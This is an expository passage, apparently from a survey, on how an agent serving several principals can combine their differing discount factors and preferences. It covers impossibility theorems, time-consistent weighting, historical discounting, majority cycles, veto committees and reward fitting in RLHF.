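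Jackson and Yariv note that their result resembles Mongin's impossibility theorem for beliefs, although neither follows from the other. If we rescale Bob's values of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on to sum to one, they look like probabilities assigned to different dates. When principals have the same tastes, an agent can average their probabilities, and it can average their values for each date too. But the averaged values don't fall by the same proportion each period, as the table of the robot's discount factors showed.

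Putting each decision to a vote fails in a different way. One might hope that the voter with the middle discount factor would settle every choice, but Jackson and Yariv give an example in which majorities go round in a circle. Three voters have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and choose between three streams, here with convenient numbers:

| Stream over three periods | Voter with 0 | Voter with 0.5 | Voter with 1 |
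|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The first and third voters prefer B to A, the first and second prefer C to B, and the second and third prefer A to C. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority rule produces such cycles for any three or more voters who share a utility function, unless a majority has the same discount factor. The published paper states the result for non-dictatorial voting methods in general.

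Stéphane Zuber's earlier paper *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) proves a related result for people who can each have their own stream of consumption. A social ranking that respects shared preferences can be time-consistent and independent of the past only if individual utilities are additive and the ranking is a weighted sum of those utilities. For the ranking to be stationary as well, meaning it doesn't change when every option is delayed equally, all individuals must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber thinks real people are unlikely to meet these conditions.

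### The theorem for reinforcement learning

Pitis proves an impossibility theorem for agents in a Markov decision process, which is a POMDP where the agent always sees the current state. The theorem assumes the following:

- Each principal and the agent rank prospects by expected utility.
- Each of them is dynamically consistent, meaning that today's ranking of plans for tomorrow is the same as tomorrow's.
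- The agent satisfies Pareto indifference, as in Harsanyi's theorem.
- The method of combining preferences works for any principals who meet the first two conditions, and every principal can make a difference to the result.

The cake problem shows why no agent can satisfy all of these. Suppose the robot will divide a cake tomorrow, and Alice and Bob again value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Compare halving the cake with a lottery that gives all of it to Alice with probability 2/3 and to Bob otherwise. Alice is indifferent, because she expects 20 either way. Bob expects 20 from halving and 10 from the lottery, so the two plans differ only in his expected utility.

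We can calculate in two ways how much better halving looks to the robot today. By Harsanyi's theorem, the robot's valuation today is a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's valuations today. Bob discounts tomorrow's difference of 10 by his own factor γ_B, so the robot's difference is

w_B × γ_B × 10.

Dynamic consistency gives the other calculation. It implies that the robot's valuation today equals today's reward plus the robot's own discount factor γ times its valuation tomorrow. Tomorrow's valuation is again a weighted sum, in which halving is ahead by w_B × 10. Seen from today, the difference is therefore

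γ × w_B × 10.

The two results must be equal, and Bob's weight isn't zero, so γ = γ_B. The same steps work with the roles swapped. A lottery that gives Bob the cake with probability 2/3 leaves him indifferent and lowers Alice's utility by 10, so γ = γ_A. The robot's discount factor must equal both Alice's and Bob's, which is impossible if theirs differ.

The general proof constructs such lotteries from three policies that two principals rank in opposite orders. It allows discount factors to depend on the state and the action, and it doesn't require the principals to share a utility function. Its Pareto condition is weaker than Jackson and Yariv's, but it relies on lotteries, which their theorem doesn't require.

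Fixed weights cause no inconsistency if all the principals have the same discount factor. Pitis notes that earlier reinforcement learning work assumed a shared discount factor without justification when it merged several tasks into one. He also asks, but does not answer, whether there might be an objectively correct time preference that a designer could impose on all the principals. Imposing one would remove the conflict, but it would override how patient Alice and Bob actually are.

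### Keeping a plan without keeping the same preferences

Pitis's proof uses Bob's weight twice, once for today's sum and once for tomorrow's, and assumes that it hasn't changed. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that sticking to a plan doesn't require this. They separate three properties of an agent's preferences:

- Time consistency: if the agent prefers one plan to another today, and both start with the same first period, it still prefers the rest of that plan tomorrow.
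- Time invariance: the agent ranks any two futures the same way tomorrow as it does today.
- Stationarity: if the agent puts the same extra period in front of two plans, its ranking of them today doesn't change.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. For example, suppose an agent's preferences satisfy the first two. Stationarity implies that the agent ranks two plans starting tomorrow as it would if they started today. Time invariance implies that it will still rank them that way when tomorrow comes. The agent is therefore time-consistent.

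A person with a constant discount factor has all three properties. The robot that averages Alice's and Bob's valuations can't be stationary, as its choices between 10 and 13 showed, so it can be time-consistent or time-invariant, but not both. Millner and Heal point out that Jackson and Yariv find time consistency impossible because they define it as a combination of stationarity and invariance. Jackson and Yariv nearly acknowledge this in a footnote, where they say that their concept is similar to sticking to plans when people evaluate consumption the same way in every period.

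Millner and Heal prove exactly which weights give each property. Suppose an agent maximises a weighted sum of utilities and gives positive weight to principals with different discount factors. It is time-invariant only if the weights never change. It is time-consistent only if principal *j*'s weight at date *t* is proportional to

w*ⱼ*β*ⱼ*ᵗ,

where w*ⱼ* is the initial weight and β*ⱼ* the discount factor. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, their shares after one period are 36% and 64%. An agent that makes its plan on the first day and never reconsiders already behaves this way. The theorems therefore leave room for a consistent agent that serves both principals, as long as its weights depend on how much time has passed.

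One interpretation of Alice's falling weight is that the agent increasingly neglects her. Millner and Heal give another, in which the agent keeps the weights equal and counts each person's utility from the first day onward, including what they have already enjoyed, discounted back to that day. The agent makes the same choices under both interpretations, because past utility can't be changed and so doesn't affect the comparison, while each person's future utility is still discounted back to the first day. We can't tell from Alice's and Bob's own choices which interpretation is right, since both imply the same preferences about the future.

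*Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a survey of this research, also recommends describing a decision-maker by a sequence of utility functions, one for each date, and uses this description to clarify what makes a decision-maker inconsistent.

### What people do when they choose for others

Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment to see how people combine the interests of others who differ in patience. According to the working paper, 60 subjects in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles each made 38 choices on behalf of a group of three. The computer then paired the subjects at random and paid each one as a member of the group their partner had chosen for.

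Jackson and Yariv used coloured tokens to represent periods, because with real delays the subjects' own impatience would have affected their choices. Blue tokens stood for the first period, red for the second and grey for the third. A group member with a discount factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. Subjects in the main sessions saw only the resulting payments, but subjects chose in much the same way in extra sessions that showed the tokens and discount factors.

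One pair of choices looked like this:

| Option | Member with 0.2 | Member with 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: 105 blue tokens | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| First choice: 160 red tokens | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| Second choice: 105 red tokens | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| Second choice: 160 grey tokens | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

The second choice is the first one delayed by a period. Someone who maximises the total picks the earlier reward in the first choice and the later reward in the second, as more than a third of the subjects did. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) report that across all the choices of this kind, three quarters of the subjects showed a present bias and fewer than 2% were consistent. About a third chose as if they cared only about the total, while the others also gave some weight to equality among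 the members' outcomes.

Millner and Heal object that the experiment tests stationarity and provides little evidence about time consistency, because no subject ever had to return to an earlier plan. This seems right, since a planner with equal initial weights who intended to keep to the plan forever would make the same two choices in the table. A proper test would let subjects choose a plan, pay out its first period, and then ask them to choose again between the remaining parts of the plans. The experiment does show that people who choose for others respond to differences in patience much as a planner maximizing a weighted sum would.

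Evidence from households fits Millner and Heal's account somewhat better. In a 2014 study they discuss, Adams and colleagues strongly rejected a model in which household members share a discount factor and have fixed weights, but found considerable support for one in which the weights shift in the time-consistent way. Adams and colleagues attributed households' inconsistency to differences in patience. Millner and Heal reply that a household whose weights shift this way is consistent, and that it takes account of what each member has already enjoyed.

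### Which property should an agent keep?

Since Alice and Bob each have both properties, their preferences don't show which one their agent should give up. Millner and Heal explore this question with an example in which twin sisters, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday. A planner divides the money equally between them and leaves.

Suppose that each sister receives $100,000, that the money earns no interest, and that each year Ada spends 10% of what she has left while Bertha spends 3%. After ten years, Ada has about $34,900 and Bertha about $73,700. A time-consistent planner who revisited the division then would change nothing, while a time-invariant planner would give the sisters an equal claim on the remaining money and move about $19,400 from Bertha to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this transfer unfair, because Ada has already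 benefited from her spending. It would also defeat its own purpose if Bertha expected it, since she would have less reason to save.

Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible when different people make the decision at each date. In their second example, a nation discovers an oil field that will last for generations, and some citizens in every generation care more about their descendants than others do. Whoever is alive decides how much to extract, probably by compromising between current views. If the mix of views stays the same, each generation weighs them in the same way and has no reason to follow its predecessors' plan. They predict that such decisions will be made this way, but they don't claim that this is fair. A household robot is more like the planner with the twins, since the same couple lives with its decisions throughout, while a family trust that serves one generation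 after another is closer to the oil field example.

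## Can memory restore consistency, and what does it cost?

A household robot can keep to its plans if it remembers how much time has passed and adjusts Alice's and Bob's weights accordingly. Pitis proves this for agents in any Markov decision process, even when a principal's discount factor depends on the state and the action. But under this rule the most patient principal eventually decides almost everything, and the principals' initial preferences bind the agent permanently.

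### How the weights have to change

Pitis's impossibility proof calculated in two ways how much the robot prefers halving tomorrow's cake to a lottery that matters only to Bob. Both calculations used the same weight for Bob. Suppose instead that his weight may change overnight from w_B to w_B′. The proof then requires

w_B × γ_B × 10 = γ × w_B′ × 10,

where γ_B is Bob's discount factor and γ is the robot's own. The two factors no longer have to be equal. Instead, w_B′ = w_Bγ_B/γ, and the matching lottery for Alice gives w_A′ = w_Aγ_A/γ. The robot's own discount factor cancels when we divide one by the other:

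w_A′/w_B′ = w_Aγ_A/(w_Bγ_B).

Pitis's Theorem 5 extends this to every history. After each step, the agent multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor. Its preferences then satisfy all the conditions of the impossibility theorem, and the plan it makes today is still the best one tomorrow.

This is possible because Pitis does not require the agent to rank futures that start from different situations. Harsanyi's theorem gives the same weights everywhere only if the agent can make those comparisons. On Tuesday, the robot only has to choose among Tuesday's options, not between those and Wednesday's. So the theorem can hold separately after each history, with different weights each time.

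The rule stops the agent from procrastinating in the earlier example, where a day of play was worth 0.5 to Alice and a day of work was worth 0.3 to Bob. Both weights start at 1, and the agent plays on the first day. The weights then become 0.5 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob.

| Plan from the second day on | Alice's part | Bob's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | 0 | 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70 | 2.70 |
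| Play once more, then always work | 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Always play | 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The agent now works, as it had planned. On the third day the weights are 0.25 and 0.81, so the case for work is even stronger.

With constant discount factors, this is Millner and Heal's time-consistent rule. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derives it for a group that owns its capital jointly and decides each period how much to consume and save. He builds on Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey's 1984 framework, in which the weights are part of the state. In his model, the changing weights follow from the conditions for a Pareto-optimal plan, so nobody has to impose them.

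### What the agent has to remember

For the consistent procrastinator, the reward for a day of play falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, and the reward for a day of work falls from 0.3 to 0.27 to 0.243. A Markovian reward can't change like this while the state stays the same, so Pitis adds one number per principal to the state. Each number starts at 1, and at each step the agent multiplies it by γⱼ/γ, the principal's discount factor divided by the agent's own. A principal's current weight is its initial weight times this number.

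Storing these numbers takes far less memory than storing the history. Over thirty days, the procrastinator could produce about a billion different sequences of work and play, but it needs to keep only two numbers.

If the discount factors are constant, the agent only needs to know the date, however many principals there are. In this example, the weights on the second day are 0.5 and 0.9 whether the agent played or worked on the first, although Pitis writes that it must remember having played. Feinberg and Shwartz likewise observe in *Mixed Criteria* that adding the date to the state turns a problem with several discount factors into an ordinary one. The agent needs the separate numbers when discount factors depend on events, for example if Alice would care less about the future after moving to another city.

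The principals must not be able to tamper with this memory. If Alice could restart the robot every morning with equal weights, it would play every day. That is worth 1.00 to her, twice what she gets from the consistent plan.

Theorem 5 leaves the agent's own discount factor open. Here are three ways to fix it for the procrastinator's first step:

| Method | Weights on the second day | Reward for play | Reward for work | Agent's discount factor |
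|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the weights as they are | 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Use the highest individual factor | 0.56 and 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| Keep the sum of the weights constant | 0.71 and 1.29 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.7 |

In each row, the rewards multiplied by the discount factor come to 0.25 and 0.27, so the agent behaves the same way. The choice matters only for judging whether the group is better off in one situation than another. Pitis regards this as an ethical question and leaves it unanswered.

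Alcalá keeps the sum of the weights constant, so the group's discount factor is the average of the individual factors under the current weights. For Alice and Bob, this gives the same rising series of factors as for the robot that kept changing its plan. That robot restarted the series every morning, while the consistent agent ties each factor to a fixed date.

### When both patience and beliefs differ

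Critch's rule multiplies the principals' weights by likelihoods, and Pitis's rule multiplies them by discount factors. Pitis leaves differing beliefs to future work, and Critch's formula does not show discount factors separately, but a short derivation combines the two rules.

Suppose that principal *j*'s utility is a discounted sum of rewards, U*ⱼ* = *r*₀ + β*ⱼr*₁ + β*ⱼ*²*r*₂ + …, where the rewards are *j*'s own. At a history *h* after *t* steps, Critch's rule picks the action *a* that maximises the sum of w*ⱼ*L*ⱼ*(*h*)E*ⱼ*[U*ⱼ* | *h*, *a*] over all principals. The current action can't affect rewards from before step *t*, so they add the same amount for every action and we can drop them. All the remaining rewards contain the factor β*ⱼ*ᵗ. Moving it outside the expectation gives

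w*ⱼ* β*ⱼ*ᵗ L*ⱼ*(*h*) × E*ⱼ*[*r*ₜ + β*ⱼr*ₜ₊₁ + … | *h*, *a*].

A principal's effective weight is therefore the product of the initial weight, the accumulated discounts, and the likelihood. The same product appeared in Blume and Easley's condition for dividing consumption, and the derivation extends it to an agent that can take any kind of action. The derivation assumes that rewards add up over time. If the discount factors vary with states and actions that the agent can observe, the product of the factors so far replaces β*ⱼ*ᵗ.

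Accuracy and patience can favor different principals. In the survival index example, Alice was right about the coin, while Bob was wrong but more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99 against her 0.95. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, accuracy alone would put Alice ahead by 7.5 to 1, while patience alone would put Bob ahead by about 62 to 1. Combined, they put Bob ahead by about 8 to 1.

Delay can also cancel a bet. Suppose Alice is again 90% sure that a cake is red, Bob is 90% sure that it is green, and their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. They start with equal weights, and the robot will look at the cake and divide it some periods from now.

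| Periods until the robot divides the cake | Alice's weight relative to Bob's if it is red | Red cake | Green cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 9.0, 5.0 or 2.8 | All to Alice | All to Bob |
| 3 or 4 | 1.5 or 0.9 | Halved | All to Bob |
| 5 or more | Below 0.5 | All to Bob | All to Bob |

If the cake is five periods away, Bob gets it even if Alice was right about the colour. She values a cake that far off at only 3% of what it would be worth to her now, so a robot with other treats to hand out could compensate her with a small, earlier one. If this is the only cake, she does badly under equal weights.

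When Alice and Bob commission the robot, each expects the likelihoods to move in their own favour, and at least one of them will be disappointed. By contrast, anyone who knows the discount factors can calculate in advance how fast they will reduce Alice's weight.

### A hotel that should wait two years

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies how to compute the best plan for an agent that adds up the utilities of principals with different discount factors. In the main example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. In any year, the agent can expand the hotel instead, which costs each owner $1 million that year and earns each of them $6 million a year from then on. Here Alice is more patient, with a discount factor of 2/3, while Bob's is 1/3. The table gives the discounted totals in millions of dollars.

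| Years of waiting before the expansion | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expands | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand at once, and Bob wants never to expand. The total is highest if the agent waits two years, because the weights change over time. Seen from any given year, delaying expansion by a year costs Alice $0.67 million and gains Bob $1.67 million, so the agent should expand as soon as Alice's weight is more than 2.5 times Bob's. The ratio of her weight to his doubles each year, from 1 to 2 to 4, and passes 2.5 after two years.

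An agent without memory can't carry out this plan, because the hotel looks the same every year until the expansion. If it always does the same thing in the same state, its best option is never to expand, which gives a total of 13.50. It can do slightly better by expanding with probability 1/4 each year, which gives 13.67. (Bahmani and colleagues report this figure for staying put with probability 1/4, which would give only 13.25.) The best probability of expanding is about 19%, which gives 13.68.

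An agent that has a memory but makes the weights equal again every year also ends up with 13.50. Each year it decides to wait two more years, so it never expands.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

Bahmani and colleagues prove that the best memoryless strategy is harder to find than the best strategy overall, so someone who accepts a slightly worse plan to get a simpler agent faces a harder planning problem. Deciding whether any memoryless strategy reaches a given total is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method works in every case unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This holds even for two principals who receive identical rewards.

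The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause of a formula. In the planning problem, each variable has one state for true and one for false, and each of these states has two exits. The first exit gives a reward of −1 now and 1 in every later period, and the second gives 1 now and −1 in every later period. When the principals' discount factors are 0.54 and 0.4, their total discounted reward is higher from the second exit if the agent arrives after two steps, and higher from the first if it arrives after three.

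An agent with a clock can take the best exit for the time at which it arrives. A memoryless agent has to treat early and late arrivals at a state alike, so it must reserve some states for early arrivals and others for late ones. It can do this without loss only if the puzzle has a solution.

Agents that count steps have an easier problem, because every other principal's weight shrinks faster than that of the most patient one. Eventually, any loss to the most patient principal outweighs all the gains that others could make. The algorithm of Bahmani and colleagues uses this in three stages:

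1. Find the best strategy for the most patient principal alone. Where actions tie, let the next most patient principal choose between them, and so on.
2. For each other action, calculate how much every principal would gain or lose if the agent took it once and then returned to this long-run strategy. Find the date after which no such departure can raise the total.
3. Work backwards from that date to the start, choosing the best action for each state and date.

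In the hotel example, the long-run strategy is to expand, and the only departure is to wait a year. After *j* years, waiting changes the total by

(5/3)(1/3)ʲ − (2/3)(2/3)ʲ,

which is 1.00 in the first year, 0.11 in the second and −0.11 in the third. It stays negative from then on, so the agent departs from the long-run strategy only in the first two years. Adding 1.00 and 0.11 to the 13.00 from expanding at once gives 14.11.

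The computing time is polynomial in the size of the problem as long as no two discount factors are extremely close together. When two are close, the less patient principal's weight fades slowly. Bahmani and colleagues give an example in which the algorithm has to look 762 steps ahead with factors of 10/19 and 11/21 (about 0.526 and 0.524), and 120,324 steps ahead with 100/199 and 101/201. This matters only if the agent must find the exact optimum, because at these discount factors rewards hundreds of steps away are worth practically nothing to any principal.

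They also timed the algorithm on randomly generated problems, using an ordinary desktop computer. With two principals, the time grew in proportion to the number of states, up to 2,000. With 30 states, it grew manageably as the number of principals rose from 2 to 101. Raising the ratio between two principals' discount factors from 1.32 to 4 cut the time from about 0.3 seconds to under 0.02. A further test with six principals went up to 100,000 states, but its main timings leave out the first stage, which takes most of the time in large problems. In all these tests the algorithm had a complete model of its environment, which an agent that learns by trial and error would lack.

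Bahmani and colleagues add the results about computing time, but the form of the best strategy was known long before. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) shows that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal strategy depends on both the date and the state at first, and later on the state alone. It also gives an algorithm for finding such a strategy. In some problems, it shows, every memoryless strategy, even a randomised one, falls short of the optimum by at least a fixed amount.

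A follow-up, *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995), covers agents that must also meet constraints, which could include a guaranteed minimum for each principal. The best strategy has the same form, except that the agent may need to randomise in the early steps. This adds at most as many extra actions as there are constraints.

### The most patient principal takes over

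The first stage of the algorithm also shows that, after a certain date, the agent does what the most patient principal wants and uses the others' wishes only to break ties. In Alcalá's model, the consumption of everyone but the most patient falls towards zero or a bare minimum, an outcome economists call Ramsey's conjecture.

How soon this happens depends on the gap in patience. If Alice's discount factor is 0.95, Bob's is 0.99 and they start with equal weights, Alice's share of the weight falls to 40% after 10 periods, 11% after 50 and under 2% after 100.

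In the extreme case of the procrastinator, the consistent plan gives Alice one day of play and then nothing. This looks defensible by first-day values, because she gets half of her maximum and Bob gets 90% of his. But from the second day on, she has as much reason to leave as a principal whose predictions have failed, even though her situation was foreseeable from the start.

Pitis objects that if the plan that is best today must stay best forever, the principals' preferences in the first period decide everything that follows. Economists call this a first-period dictatorship. It may be harmless if those preferences never change, but a couple may want different things after ten years with a robot, and a family trust may outlive everyone who set it up. Pitis argues that the living should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

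One natural response is to treat the decision-maker at each date as a separate person and give each a positive weight, but this only replaces dictatorship by the first decision-maker with dictatorship by the first few. With infinitely many dates, the weights can have a finite sum only if they eventually become tiny. If each weight is half the one before, for example, the first ten decision-makers hold 99.9% of the total.

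Another response is to ignore dates and choose the unchanging policy that works best on average over all the situations it leads to. The procrastinator would then always work, for a total of 3.00. This time-neutral choice is not Pareto-optimal, because playing on the first day and working every day after would give 3.20 as judged on that day and still leave every later decision-maker with 3.00. Pitis relates this to a known conflict in economics, where no rule can be Pareto-optimal and also treat every generation equally.

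### Sharing control with later preferences

Pitis proposes two compromises, both of which rely on the first decision-maker caring very little about the distant future. If the agent plays once and then works for 30 days, the first decision-maker gets 3.09, more than the 3.00 from always working, even if nothing of value happens afterwards.

Under *N*-step commitment, the agent follows the consistent rule for *N* steps and then resets the weights. The procrastinator plays on the first day of each cycle and works on the others. Judged on the first day, a 10-day cycle is worth 3.04 and a 30-day cycle 3.19, compared with 3.20 for full consistency. Each reset lets the agent take later preferences into account, but it also makes the agent drop its old plan abruptly and give earlier preferences no weight.

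Historical discounting makes the change gradual. At each step, the agent updates principal *j*'s number *yⱼ* by the usual rule and then mixes in the weight *vⱼ* that the current decision-maker would choose if starting afresh:

new *yⱼ* = η × *yⱼ*γ*ⱼ*/γ + (1 − η) × *vⱼ*.

The parameter η lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the agent is fully consistent, and at 0, it starts afresh at every step. If preferences stay fixed and η is high enough, the procrastinator plays once and then works forever, avoiding the repeated days of play that *N*-step commitment brings.

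Pitis tests the method in an example where preferences shift over the first ten steps from daily play to an occasional day off. A day off is worth 0.5, with a patient discount factor of 0.9, but only if there hasn't been another recently. The last column gives the resulting plan's value under the first day's preferences.

| η | What the agent does | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
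| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the first decision-maker gives up almost nothing, but the new taste takes 50 steps to affect what the agent does. At 0.90, it takes only 14 steps, but the first decision-maker gives up about 3%. In both cases the agent is no longer fully consistent, because it will later depart from the plan that looked best at the start.

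Historical discounting also makes the agent's own discount factor matter. Rescaling all the weights was harmless while the agent only compared them with each other, but the agent now mixes old weights with fresh ones, so the scale of the old weights affects the result. Suppose Alice's and Bob's discount factors are again 0.5 and 0.9, their fresh weights are always equal, and η is 0.9. In the long run, Alice's weight settles at 20% of Bob's if the agent's own factor is 0.9, and at about 35% if it is 1. A designer who uses this method therefore has to decide what the agent's discount factor should be, a question that Pitis left open.

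In both cases, Alice keeps some influence permanently. Whether she should depends on who the principals are. If the same two people share the robot throughout, Alice has already had her early treats, and restoring her weight is like giving the patient twin's savings to the sister who has spent her own. Historical discounting is easier to defend for a family trust, because the people who gain influence later had no part in the original plan.

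## What goals result from voting, vetoes or pooled feedback?

Every rule described so far needs weights for the principals, at least at the start, and many groups never agree on any. They may instead vote on each decision or let any member block changes. Companies that train chatbots use another method, fitting a single goal to many people's comparisons. None of these methods requires weights, but the resulting agent may have no single goal, or one that few of its principals would choose.

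### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose Alice, Bob and Dan jointly own a painting, and a dealer charges $10 to swap it for another. Their robot accepts any swap that a majority wants.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Landscape | Portrait | Still life |
| Bob | Portrait | Still life | Landscape |
| Dan | Still life | Landscape | Portrait |

Alice and Dan prefer the landscape to the portrait, Alice and Bob prefer the portrait to the still life, and Bob and Dan prefer the still life to the landscape. Suppose the robot starts with the landscape, each swap costs $10, and everyone thinks a painting they like better is worth that price. The robot swaps the landscape for the still life, then the still life for the portrait, then the portrait for the landscape. A majority approves each swap, but the household ends up with the same painting and $30 less, so all three people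 are worse off.

No utility function can describe this robot's choices, because it would have to rate the landscape above the portrait, the portrait above the still life, and the still life above the landscape. Memory helps only a little, because a robot that refuses to go back to a painting it has given up still pays $20 and stops at the portrait, although Alice and Dan preferred the original landscape. A knockout vote before any swap would save on fees, but the painting left out of the first round always wins the second, so whoever sets the order chooses the painting.

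Such cycles are fairly rare in small groups. Three people can rank three options in 216 combinations, and 12 of these produce a cycle. Cycles can't arise if the paintings differ only in size and everyone prefers sizes closer to their own favourite. The middle person's favourite then beats any larger painting, because everyone whose favourite is smaller still also votes for it, and it beats any smaller painting in the same way.

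Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing how votes are counted does not remove the problem in general. If a method always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only the voters' rankings of those two, then it must always follow the strict preferences of one particular voter.

### An agent that moves only when everyone approves

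Under a veto rule, the robot keeps what it has unless everyone accepts a change. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, gives the example of a two-member committee ordering pizza. One member prefers pepperoni and the other prefers mushrooms, so the committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. The committee's preferences are incomplete, meaning that it ranks neither pizza above the other but isn't indifferent between them. An indifferent committee would accept either swap.

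Wentworth shows that we can describe any agent as a committee of this kind if it chooses among finitely many options and its preferences contain no cycles. His main real-world example is a financial market, where traders accept only deals that leave none of them worse off. Their response to an offer depends on how past deals have divided their wealth, so the market's apparent preferences depend on its history.

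*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023) later argued that such a committee has a reason to complete its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell use themselves, John and David, as the principals. The table leaves out a topping that both like best and adds a column for the sum of their utilities.

| Topping | David | John | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
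| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Both principals prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. We can't represent this by giving equal utility to any two toppings they disagree about. Pepperoni and mushroom would then each have the same utility as anchovy, and so the same utility as each other, even though both principals prefer pepperoni.

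Suppose a robot acts for David and John and treats toppings they disagree about as interchangeable. It could swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom. The men disagree about each swap, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both end up worse off. A robot that remembers giving up pepperoni can avoid this by refusing anything that both men rank below it. A strict veto rule also prevents it, since at least one of them would block each swap.

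The veto rule can miss gains, though. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza, one neighbour will give them anchovy for mushroom, and another will give them pepperoni for anchovy. John vetoes the first swap, so they keep the mushroom pizza, although two concessions would have got them pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* draws the same distinction between avoiding sure losses and the stronger requirement of taking sure gains.

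### What an agreement in advance can add

Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is a contract in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. To see the contract's effect, suppose they start with plain cheese and receive two offers, one after the other. Each is equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni, in exchange for whatever they have.

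| | Chance of mushroom | Chance of anchovy | Chance of pepperoni | Expected utility for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 | 2.11 |
| Both sign the contract | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | 2.22 |

The contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, so John and David both gain. With other offers, they may need to randomise. If the second offer is pepperoni half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the contract gives John a gain of 0.25 and David nothing. If they instead toss a coin at the start to decide whether David gives up his veto, each gains about 0.08.

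Under the contract, David and John rank pepperoni above anchovy, anchovy above mushroom, and mushroom above cheese. The sum of their utilities gives the same order, as does any weight for David between one third and two thirds, so by signing they have in effect agreed on a range of weights. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a group with gaps like this can always find a contract that improves on them, though its members must bargain over which one to sign. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch, not a rigorous proof. They also note that if David and John disagree about which offers to expect, the two may find no version that suits both, but they could then add bets to the contract.

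The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that let people shut them down, so the argument threatened his proposal. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, he objected that the committee misses gains only because it judges one swap at a time. An agent that knows both neighbours' offers in advance can accept anchovy to get pepperoni, without deciding how anchovy compares with the other two. Wentworth answered that agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley replied that an agent can treat uncertain offers as a gamble.

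Suppose the second neighbour might not turn up. John gets 2 from keeping the mushroom pizza. Accepting anchovy gets him 3 if the pepperoni offer comes and 1 if it doesn't, so he should accept if the chance of the offer is above one half. But this works only if David will later let the anchovy go, and by then David would rather keep it. A single agent with incomplete preferences can carry out its own plan, but John has to rely on David's promise to give up the anchovy. Thornley's reply therefore works better for one agent with several utility functions than for a group whose members can each use a veto.

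Thornley also showed that a commitment doesn't always help. Suppose David and John must choose between anchovy and pepperoni now. Half the time, choosing anchovy would lead to an offer of a larger pepperoni pizza, and the other half, choosing pepperoni would lead to an offer of a larger anchovy pizza. Whichever topping they commit to, they miss a better pizza half the time.

### One reward fitted to many people's answers

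Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then fit a reward function, which gives each answer *a* a number *r*(*a*), and train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. The usual fitting method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people choose *a* over *b* with probability

e^(*r*(*a*)) / [e^(*r*(*a*)) + e^(*r*(*b*))],

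and picks the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. The formula has one reward per answer, whoever is comparing. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the imaginary person with these rewards a "mythical user".

An agent that maximises such a reward has a single goal. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what that goal is when people disagree. If developers compare every pair of answers equally often and don't restrict the reward each answer can get, the fitted rewards rank answers by their average win rate. This is the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by adding up how many others each voter ranks below it.

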